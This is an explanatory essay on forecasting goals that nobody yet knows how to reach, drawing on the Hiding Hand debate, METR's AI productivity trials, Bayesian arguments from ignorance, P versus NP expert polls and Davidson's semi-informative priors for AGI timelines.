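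These students were making choices, not estimating probabilities, and someone can pick a difficult assignment for next term while knowing how difficult it is. But if people think less about feasibility when a goal is far away, they may never look for a way to reach it, and so never notice that they can't find one. The hypothesis would then apply only to people who have started to ask how the goal could be reached. A supporter of a distant goal might become more doubtful when asked for a method, then overconfident once she had one.

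A direct test would show some people a plausible plan for each of a set of goals, show others only the goals, and compare both groups' estimates with what happened. If the hypothesis is right, people without plans should underestimate their chances on goals that can be reached in many ways they haven't thought of, and people with plans should overestimate the chance that the plans they were shown will work. The experiments described here do not include such a comparison, and they support the claim about planners much better than the claim about people without a plan.

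### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the difficulties they will face and their own ingenuity in overcoming them, which he called the principle of the Hiding Hand. On this account, the two errors offset each other. Planners who foresaw the difficulties but not the solutions would refuse to start. Because they foresee neither, they start, get stuck, have to be inventive and, in Hirschman's words, "sometimes even succeed" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle*, 2019).

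Hirschman based the hiding hand principle on eleven projects. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein studied a much larger sample and found that his pattern was rare. More often, planners underestimated costs and overestimated benefits, so no unexpected benefits offset the extra costs. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg also rejected the principle in a statistical test (p < 0.0001).

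*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) examines 2,062 public projects of eight types in 104 countries. According to the construction magazine ENR, it found that planners overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs by between 50% and 200%, depending on the type of project. If planners promise £1.50 of benefits for every £1 spent, a 50% overestimate means that the project only breaks even, and a 200% overestimate means that it returns 50p.

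*Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, a reply to Flyvbjerg, argues that he tested a straw man version of Hirschman's idea. His test assumes that if Hirschman was right, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs exceed theirs. In the reply's own sample of 161 World Bank projects, the Hiding Hand was more common than the planning fallacy.

An invented example shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost £100 million and bring £200 million in benefits, but it costs £210 million and brings £230 million. Costs have risen by 110% and benefits by only 15%, so the dam counts against Hirschman in Flyvbjerg's test. Yet it was worth building, and planners who had known the true cost but not the extra benefits would have rejected it, which is just the kind of case Hirschman had in mind. Such cases require benefits to exceed their forecast, however, and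 Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found that benefits usually fall short.

These samples include only projects that went ahead, so they cannot show how often people wrongly reject projects. If planners abandoned a good dam because they could not see how to deal with the rock beneath it, it does not appear in the samples. The data show that ignorance is expensive for many projects that people start, but they do not measure what people lose by not starting others, which matters most for a goal without a known method. Flyvbjerg replies that planners do not need to be ignorant, since some large projects do finish on time and within budget, and careful estimates can help to find them.

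### Predicting the benefit of AI tools

Forecasts can also go wrong when people know the task well but are unsure what a new tool will add. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for.

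| Estimate or result | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The measured slowdown is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Like the thesis students' forecasts, the programmers' forecasts were informative. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged the effect of the AI, and doing the work barely corrected that mistake. A student finds out that her prediction was wrong when the date passes, but a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken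 without AI.

The experts had no plan for any of the tasks, yet they were more optimistic than the programmers, which fits poorly with the idea that people become less optimistic when someone else does the work. The experts may have been taking an outside view, since earlier trials had found that AI saved time. For instance, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. But those engineers worked on a task that the researchers had set, whereas METR's programmers worked on large projects that they already knew thoroughly. Becker and colleagues found evidence that this familiarity contributed to the slowdown, and warned against applying their result to other settings or to later AI systems.

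METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, so the tasks on which people expected AI to help most were often missing. METR thinks AI probably speeds up programmers more than it did in early 2025, but cannot say by how much.

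Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, and median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR (2026) warns that such answers may be too high, since the programmers in the first trial overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans slightly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier error and corrected for it, but they may have corrected too much, or may do work that AI helps with less.

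## When the lack of a known method is evidence against a goal

People who see no way to reach a goal often add that nobody else has found one. People sometimes fail for a long time at a goal that turns out to be achievable, as they did with flight before the first powered aeroplane flew in 1903. They have also failed for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, and few people expect one.

This argument, the no-known-method inference, runs as follows:

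1. People have looked for a method of reaching the goal.
2. If there were a method, they would probably have found it.
3. They have not found one.
4. So there is probably no method.

It is usually easy to check whether people have looked for a method and whether they have found one, so most of the disagreement is about the second premise, that the search would have found a method if one existed. The probability of this, called search power, measures how strong the premise is.

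### Reasoning from what people don't know

People make a similar inference about their own memories. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he had not, because he would have remembered it. They then gave 14 students short stories and asked how likely certain events were, on a scale from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one story, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten it.

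| What the story said | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing about whether the person remembered the event | 1.26 |
| A novice did not remember it | −0.10 |
| An expert did not remember it | −1.46 |

The rating also fell further when the event was memorable. It dropped from 2.39 to −0.97 for things like seeing a robin, but only from 0.12 to −0.59 for things like seeing a wren. The students were in effect estimating search power, which depends on how easy the thing is to find and how good the searcher is. The experiment was small, though, and it didn't test whether the students' inferences were right.

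This kind of reasoning is called the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that it can be strong or weak, depending on the probabilities. Textbooks since John Locke have classed it as a fallacy. A standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't, and Oaksford and Hahn conclude that such examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Scientists routinely use the same form of argument when they argue that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects.

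Most people seem to treat the lack of a known method as evidence against a goal. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, asked 73 people to read short dialogues and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced one of the speakers should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and arguments from a less reliable one 3.21. Whether the argument was for or against the claim made much less difference (4.53 and 4.27). In two experiments summarised in Improbable Research's *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2016), people also considered how surprising an absence was, roughly in line with probability theory.

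Something's absence from a list is the strongest evidence against it when the list is complete. In an example that Hahn and colleagues repeat, a passenger wants to know whether a train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. If the timetable does not mention Hatfield, the train does not stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. The sonar surveys of Loch Ness are less conclusive, but the blogger telescoper (2013) argues in *Evidence, Absence, and the Type II Monster* that they count against almost every kind of monster proposed. Searchers know how big the loch is and how much of it they have covered, whereas people looking for a cure or a proof can rarely say what share of the possible methods they have tried.

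### What a failed search does to the estimate

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a method exists, and let s be the search power. A search can fail in two ways. Either a method exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − s), or there is no method, which has probability 1 − p. Therefore:

P(a method exists, given that the search failed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

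Hahn and colleagues use a more general formula for drug tests, in which s is the test's sensitivity and the test can give false alarms. The version here leaves out false alarms by assuming that nobody mistakes a method that fails for one that works.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% estimate that a method exists. If a weak search (s = 0.2) finds none, her estimate should fall to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. If the search was strong instead (s = 0.95), it should fall to 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. The table shows how much the result also depends on her starting estimate.

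| Before the search | After a failed search with s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 31% |

A long history of failure can reflect low search power if the attempts all repeated the same approach. If ten teams search independently and each has a 20% chance of finding an existing method, their combined search power is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and their failure lowers a 50% estimate that a method exists to about 10%. If all ten repeat the same approach, their combined search power is still 20%, and their failure lowers the estimate only to about 44%.

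### Gold from lead

Medieval alchemists failed to turn lead into gold because, as CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* explains, chemical methods cannot turn one element into another. But a lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so removing three protons from lead makes gold. This happens in the Large Hadron Collider when two lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at almost the speed of light and their electromagnetic fields knock protons loose.

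Physicists working on the collider's ALICE experiment have measured how often lead turns into gold there. Between 2015 and 2018, the collider made about 86 billion gold nuclei, which together weighed 29 trillionths of a gram and lasted a tiny fraction of a second. Gibney (2025) reports that another CERN accelerator had already turned lead into gold between 2002 and 2004.

Alchemists tried to make gold from other metals by chemical methods, which is impossible, though nuclear methods can do it. Their failures were strong evidence against chemical methods but no evidence against nuclear ones, which they had no means of trying. Suppose an alchemist starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that a chemical method exists, a 10% chance that only some other kind exists, and a 50% chance that none does. A chemical search with a 95% chance of finding any chemical method that exists then fails. The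 three possibilities now have weights of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50, so the chance that some method exists is 0.12/0.62, or 19%. If he wrongly assumed that the search was 95% likely to find a method of any kind, he would get 5%. Even a perfect chemical search would leave him at 17%.

But the alchemists hoped to get rich, and the collider would have to make trillions of times more gold to produce a piece of jewellery. People who doubted that lead could be turned into gold at a profit have been right so far.

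The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a mistake like the imaginary alchemist's. In September 1933 he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason, because physicists were bombarding atoms with charged particles, most of which missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of a different method, using neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If one neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more, the reaction would keep itself going.

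Szilard did not know which element would do this. Chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could be split at the end of 1938, and physicists in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reactor in December 1942. Rutherford had strong evidence against the method he described, but James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only in 1932, so hardly anyone had looked for a method that used it.

Perpetual motion is different because a law of nature rules out even the methods that nobody has tried. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines. Its members knew some mechanics and had seen many machines fail, but those failures could not rule out every untried design. Physicists did not establish the general law of conservation of energy until the mid-1800s. A machine that did useful work forever without fuel would have to create energy from nothing,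 so the law rules out every design, including those that use effects unknown in 1775.

### Whether a method exists and when someone will find it

The formula gives only the probability that a method exists, which is the first of the three factors in the chance of reaching a goal by a given date. A claim that the goal won't be reached by next year needs an argument about how fast the search is going. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a method exists. Then p = 1, and the formula gives 1 however often people have failed. If the search has a 2% chance of succeeding in any year, she should still bet heavily against success by next year, but she should bet on success within fifty years, since the chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

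Forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong even when they come from the people searching for the method. Wilbur Wright said in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901, after disappointing trials with gliders, that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. His forecast allowed that a method existed, so his error was about how long it would take to find.

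A search can also succeed after failing for a very long time. Mathematicians had been trying for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a mathematician working with an AI system produced a computer-checked proof in November 2026.

### What computer scientists think about P versus NP

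The P versus NP problem has prompted the most open discussion among experts of whether the lack of a known method is evidence against a goal. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), P contains the problems that a computer can easily solve, and NP contains those whose solutions are easy to check, such as Sudoku. "Easily" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question is whether P and NP are the same.

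SAT is the problem in NP of deciding whether a given logical formula can be made true. A fast method for SAT would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP, so P = NP exactly when a fast method for SAT exists.

The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his colleagues three times and reported the answers in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (2012) and *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). The last column of the table leaves out people who gave another answer or no answer.

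| Poll | People | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other or undecided | P ≠ NP, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 30% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 8% | 9% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 88% |

Among people who took a side, the share who answered P ≠ NP hardly changed, although *Guess Which Way?* (2024) describes these results as growing confidence in that answer. The change came from undecided people disappearing, possibly because the 2019 poll used survey software that steered everyone towards yes or no. In that poll, 99% of the people whom Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem answered P ≠ NP, as did 87% of the others.

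Many of the experts treat the failure to find a fast algorithm as evidence that none exists. In the 2002 poll, Richard Karp, who had shown that many well-known problems are as hard as SAT, wrote that the only argument he could offer was that all efforts to find one had failed. Jim Owings asked why nobody had found the algorithm if there was one: "How clever can it be?" Moshe Vardi called this "a very weak argument", because there are a great many possible algorithms and people have only begun to explore them. In *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (2019), Gasarch says he does not know whether fifty years of failure is a long or a short time in mathematics.

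These people agree about the history but disagree about how likely past searches were to find a method if one existed. Vardi's side can point to testing whether a number is prime. Computer scientists knew by the mid-1970s that this problem was in NP, but nobody proved that it was in P until 2002. The precedent is imperfect because fast tests that relied on random choices had already suggested that the problem was easy, and there are no comparable signs that SAT is easy.

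A few experts give reasons that do not depend on failed searches. In the 2012 poll, the mathematician Timothy Gowers bases his belief that P ≠ NP partly on an analogy with a pair of classes in another branch of mathematics that are known to differ. He adds that the analogy fails in at least one case.

### Two failed searches

Computer scientists have found neither a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems nor a proof that none exists (P ≠ NP). Most experts treat the first failure as stronger evidence of impossibility than the second, because they think an algorithm would have been easier to find if it existed. Anyone with a clever idea might find an algorithm, but a proof has to rule out every possible fast algorithm. The mathematician John Conway suggested in 2002 that people had come late to the subject and had not yet developed techniques for proving that computations are hard.

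Gasarch tested how far people hold this view by asking those who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine three respected colleagues telling them that somebody had solved the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 80% would still have guessed P ≠ NP, while Gasarch would have switched to P = NP.

Switching is reasonable on plausible numbers. Suppose someone is 90% sure that P ≠ NP, and thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody would prove P = NP this year if it were true, but only a 0.2% chance that somebody would prove P ≠ NP if that were true. After the visit, the weights are 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for P = NP and 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018 for P ≠ NP, so she should be about 74% sure that P = NP. The poll may understate how many people think this way, because several respondents pointed out that the colleagues Gasarch named all believe that P ≠ NP.

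Forecasts of when somebody would solve the problem have done poorly. Of the 79 people who gave a date or said "never" in 2002, 17 expected a solution before 2020, and all 17 were wrong. In the 1970s Michael Sipser bet an ounce of gold that a solution would come by the end of the century, and he had to pay. In 2012 Gowers gave the problem a half-life of thirty years, which means about a 2% chance of a solution in any one year. He said he would lengthen the half-life if the problem were still open in 2300, so he would eventually treat a long failure as evidence that the search is slower than he thought.

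In 2019, Lance Fortnow compared people who think P = NP to people who think Elvis is still alive. He wrote in Computational Complexity (2026) that he did not expect a proof settling P versus NP in his lifetime, by people or machines. Part of his argument was that the problems AI had solved by June 2026 were far from those for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those prize problems, so its proof five months later weakens that part of the argument. It is much weaker evidence about P versus NP itself, which may need quite different ideas.

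The formula assumes that nobody mistakes a failure for a success. In this field, that is true only after other people have checked the work. *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) counts 116 claimed solutions up to September 2016, of which 62 concluded that P = NP and 49 that P ≠ NP. Ronald Fagin told Gasarch that he had proved a closely related statement at least twice and its opposite at least twice. None of these proofs held up for more than about three days.

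### A fast method that nobody recognises

A proof that P = NP might not help anyone solve anything. Donald Knuth complains in the 2019 poll that people forget the question is only whether a fast algorithm exists, not whether anyone knows it. Mathematicians have proved that a fast membership test exists for certain families of networks but, with a few exceptions, do not know what the test is. The algorithm could also be too slow to use. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on a problem of size n is fast by the official definition, but for n = 10 it would need more steps than any computer could ever carry out.

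According to Computational Complexity (2018), Leonid Levin showed that anyone could write a program today that, if P = NP, solves SAT quickly for all but a finite number of formulas. So if P = NP, people already have something very close to a fast method without knowing it, like the agents in Naumov and Tao's work who have a strategy but do not know that one exists.

### Proofs that a technique cannot work

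Computer scientists have also proved that some families of techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP. In 2012 Scott Aaronson listed three such barriers: relativization, natural proofs and algebrization. Relativization concerns what would happen if every computer had an oracle, a hypothetical device that instantly answers one kind of question. P and NP would be equal with some oracles and different with others. An argument that works with every oracle would therefore prove something false for some of them, so it cannot settle the original question.

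A failed attempt affects the estimate differently from a barrier, which is a result showing that a whole family of techniques cannot work. When a good mathematician tries a technique and fails, someone cleverer might still succeed with it. A barrier rules the technique out for everyone but leaves open techniques outside that family. For example, learning that chemistry cannot turn lead into gold doesn't rule out using nuclear reactions.

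A barrier can also make a goal look further away while making past failures to reach it less discouraging. If every attempt to prove P ≠ NP used techniques that could not have worked, the attempts would have failed whether or not a proof exists, so their failure is almost no evidence that there isn't one. In 2002, Gasarch thought that the only real progress on the problem had been in showing which techniques do not work.

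Nobody knows of a barrier this strong against fast algorithms for factoring, the problem of splitting a number into primes, but there is a narrower one. In his own answers, Gasarch paraphrases Samuel Wagstaff's explanation that the best known methods all depend on finding numbers with only small factors, and that no method of this kind will be fast enough to put factoring in P. Gasarch notes that a method based on a new idea might be fast enough. Tom Wong thinks a fast algorithm is unlikely because so much effort has gone into factoring, while Peter Shor, who discovered a fast method for quantum computers, sees no particular reason why there could not be one for ordinary computers too.

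### Counting the sceptics who were right

People who deny that the lack of a known method is evidence against a goal often list experts, such as Rutherford, who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected examples in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and divided the errors into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the decisive facts are still undiscovered, as uranium fission was in 1933. Clarke also proposed that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is impossible is very probably wrong.

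A list of mistaken sceptics cannot support that claim without a count of the sceptics who were right. Fifty mistaken experts would be alarming out of a hundred, but reassuring out of a thousand. Correct sceptics are also harder to notice. Rutherford was shown to be wrong when a reactor started up, but no single event can show that perpetual motion will never be achieved. The Paris Academy's sound decision in 1775 to stop examining perpetual motion machines is rarely mentioned. In the same decision, the Academy refused to examine any more attempts to square the circle, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882.

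Computer scientists cite widely shared guesses that proved wrong and others that proved right. Introducing the 2012 poll, Lane Hemaspaandra recalls three beliefs about other classes of problem that most of his field held until proofs overturned them. *Guess Which Way?* gives cases that most people guessed correctly, such as the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Neither gives the share of all such guesses that turned out to be right, which a forecaster would need. Hemaspaandra draws a more modest lesson, that researchers should spend some of their time trying to prove the opposite of what they believe.

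### Whatever the laws of nature do not forbid

The physicist David Deutsch starts from the opposite presumption. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if people could never bring about some physical change, whatever they knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and such a regularity is a law. So either a law forbids the change or people could bring it about with the right knowledge. His rule resembles the adult default of treating events as possible unless something would prevent them, but Deutsch offers an argument for it.

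If the rule is right, the lack of a known method isn't evidence about whether an outcome is physically possible. But the rule leaves most practical questions open, because the right knowledge may be expensive to use, slow to find or out of reach of the people who need it. Making gold in a collider satisfies the rule, and so does opening Maisy's safe, which anyone with the right ten digits can do. A defender of Deutsch can reply that knowledge also makes things cheaper, as it has with computing, but the argument doesn't imply that it will do so for a particular goal or by a particular date.

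Deutsch would not use the rule to predict dates. Aaronson cites the same book for the view that nobody can give even a probability for a future event to the extent that it depends on knowledge people have yet to create. Aaronson agrees about P versus NP, and says he cannot tell whether a proof will take decades, centuries or millennia. If this view is applied strictly, nobody can estimate the second factor, the chance that people find an existing method in time. Experts are still willing to guess, as Gowers did with his half-life, and a wide guess is more useful than none to someone deciding whether to fund the search.

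The rule also assumes that people know what the laws forbid. In the 2012 poll, Oded Goldreich objected to the usual case for quantum computers on these grounds. He called it a mistake to infer that something can be done in real life because current theory does not rule it out. Aaronson expected quantum computers to prove compatible with the laws of physics. The rule gives no guidance on P versus NP, because nobody knows whether mathematics forbids a fast method for SAT. It does if P ≠ NP. Chaos and the limits of computation restrict what even a very knowledgeable agent can do.

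### Showing that something could work before anyone can build it

An engineer can sometimes show that a machine is possible without knowing how to build it. The nanotechnology researcher K. Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering. The engineer designs a machine using only well-established physics, then calculates whether it would work. She chooses designs that are easy to analyse, even if others would perform better, and leaves large safety margins. If a part needs to withstand 10 units of force and she calculates that it can withstand 100, it would still be strong enough even if her estimate were five times too high. The result is a lower bound on what future engineers should be able to achieve.

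In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations, based on well-known physics, showing that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach space. Nobody flew a liquid-fuelled rocket until 1926. Before then, someone who reasoned only from the lack of a working rocket would have missed this evidence that spaceflight was achievable.

In *Nanosystems* (1992) Drexler applied the approach to machines that would build products by placing reactive molecules precisely. He analysed how such machines would perform, but nobody could make the parts. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the machines could not work because the "fingers" needed to control every atom in a reaction would be too thick to fit and would stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already assemble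 molecules with precision. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

Drexler replies by citing living cells as a precedent, and Smalley answers that cells did not overcome the same obstacle. Safety margins do not settle a dispute like this, because they protect a design against errors in the quantities the engineer has calculated, but not against a chemical effect she has left out. Predictions about rockets were safer because the laws of motion left little room for unexpected effects.

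In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question. It accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict their eventual speed, error rates, efficiency or range of reactions. It recommended funding researchers who could test the models experimentally.

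## Base rates for goals that nobody yet knows how to reach

A forecaster who cannot settle a technical dispute like Drexler and Smalley's may still have to say how likely success is by a certain date. Planners can estimate the cost of a railway from the costs of finished ones, but when nobody has reached a goal, the only past attempts are failures. The forecaster can still consider how long people have been trying, and how long it took to reach other goals that once looked as hard.

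### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed at the outset that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. This gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2), so someone who has seen three sunrises should be 80% sure of a fourth.

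The same rule works for failures. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, so by 2020 they had failed for 64 years, and the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years is:

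65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also gives a 50% chance that researchers would have succeeded in their first year, and a 91% chance in their first ten. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have accepted those odds in 1956. The odds also depend on how long a trial is assumed to last, which should make no difference. The 91% becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years, and 99% if each lasts a month.

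### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson keeps the method but lets the forecaster choose f, the probability that the first trial succeeds. After n failures:

P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (n + 1/f)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2. Multiplying the chances of failure as before gives the probability of success within the next m trials:

P(success within m trials) = m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

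With f = 1/300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, the probability of reaching the goal is 16/379, or about 4%. The table shows the results for other values of f.

| Chance of success in the first year (f) | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance of success within 16 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |
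| 1/3000 | 1/3064 | 0.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure would shock someone who started with f = 1/2 but would hardly surprise someone who started with f = 1/1000. A value of f can also be read as a waiting time, because the chance of success reaches 50% after 1/f − 1 trials. A forecaster who picks f = 1/300 is saying that in 1956 she would have given a 50% chance of success within 299 years.

The formula assumes a moderate rate of learning from failure. In the full version, n is divided by a number v, which is smaller when the forecaster is less sure how hard the goal is. If f is 1/100 and people then fail for 50 years, the annual chance falls to 1/150 with v = 1 and to 1/600 with v = 0.1. Davidson thinks the steeper fall makes sense only if the goal was bound to be either very easy or very hard, and he prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

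Under both rules, the chance of success approaches 100% if people try for long enough, so both also assume that the goal can be reached. Davidson's main estimate therefore starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. With f = 1/300, the first 64 years had only an 18% chance of success, so the search had low power, in the sense used earlier for failed searches. The failure raises the chance that AGI is impossible from 10% to about 12%, and allowing for that chance lowers the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.7%.

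### Choosing the first figure

Since f matters so much, Davidson estimated it from four reference classes. He considers the most relevant class to be goals that a serious scientific field is trying to reach. He lists 11 major advances that scientists and engineers achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, this gives f = 1/76, but the list leaves out the fields that failed. His conservative figure for this class is 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century.

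Technologies that transform work and society are another class. Davidson assumes there have been two so far and infers that f should be below 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures give an estimate of about 1/170. They have the best data of the four classes, but he considers them the least like AGI.

The remaining class is a check on the others. If scientists are now trying to build ten transformative technologies, the same method should not predict that several will arrive at once. Suppose people have already worked on each for 64 years. The expected number of arrivals in the next decade is then 0.8 with f = 1/50 and 0.3 with f = 1/300. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5, so 1/50 looks too high. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum discussion of his report, suggested similar tests using technologies such as mind reading and medicine that extends life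 faster than people age.

Davidson calls all four arguments weak. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

### What counts as a trial, and since when

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work that AI researchers had done, or in the computing used to develop the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain an unusually large share of the trials.

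| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, low f | AGI by 2036, central f | AGI by 2036, high f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in computing | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The start date matters less, unless it is very early. With f = 1/100 and each calendar year counted as a trial, the estimate is 12% if the trials began in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 9% if they began in 1956. It falls to 3% if they began around 1650, when philosophers started trying to represent reasoning with symbols.

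Someone could argue that people have wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then lowers the estimate to about 0.2%, but gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a modern one. When Davidson weighted years by technological progress, the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years. With f = 1/300, adding those 139 years lowers the estimate from 4% to 3%.

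Davidson combined these versions into an overall estimate of 8% by 2036, and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

### The 2021 estimate since then

Davidson described his result as a starting point. It deliberately leaves out how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are getting closer, which he acknowledged some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made the near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI.

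The omission looks more serious in 2026, when AI systems are solving open mathematical problems. If no existing system counts as AGI, the rule adds six failures for the six years since 2020. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 16/379 (4.2%) to 10/379 (2.6%). It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress in those years. Davidson's next major model, from early 2023, was based on computing rather than on counting failures.

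One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the framework useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial whose probability could inform estimates for later ones. The complaint is fair if f is read literally, but Davidson chose f by asking how likely success would be over several decades, and people can discuss that without agreeing on what happened in the first year.

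Another critic, in the discussion of the *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thought the estimate too low because the number of people interested in when AI will arrive has been growing. If it keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of all the people who ever ask the question will ask it during the last doubling, so anyone asking it should expect to be near the end. However, people could have made this argument at any point in the growth, and the early ones would have been wrong.

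### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports the data behind the 1/170 figure. In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020.

Many of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have overstated how quickly mathematicians solve them. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts an open conjecture as unsolved up to its present age and assumes nothing about what happens afterwards. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely. By this estimate, half of notable conjectures are still open after 117 years, and a quarter after 234. Gowers's half-life of thirty years for P versus NP was optimistic by comparison.

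An exponential curve also means that a conjecture open for 170 years has the same chance of being resolved next year as a new one, about 1 in 170. Under Davidson's rule with f = 1/170, its chance would have halved to 1 in 340. Long failure therefore doesn't seem to be a sign of unusual difficulty. The chance may have stayed constant because more mathematicians were working in later years, which would have made up for the greater difficulty of the conjectures that were left.

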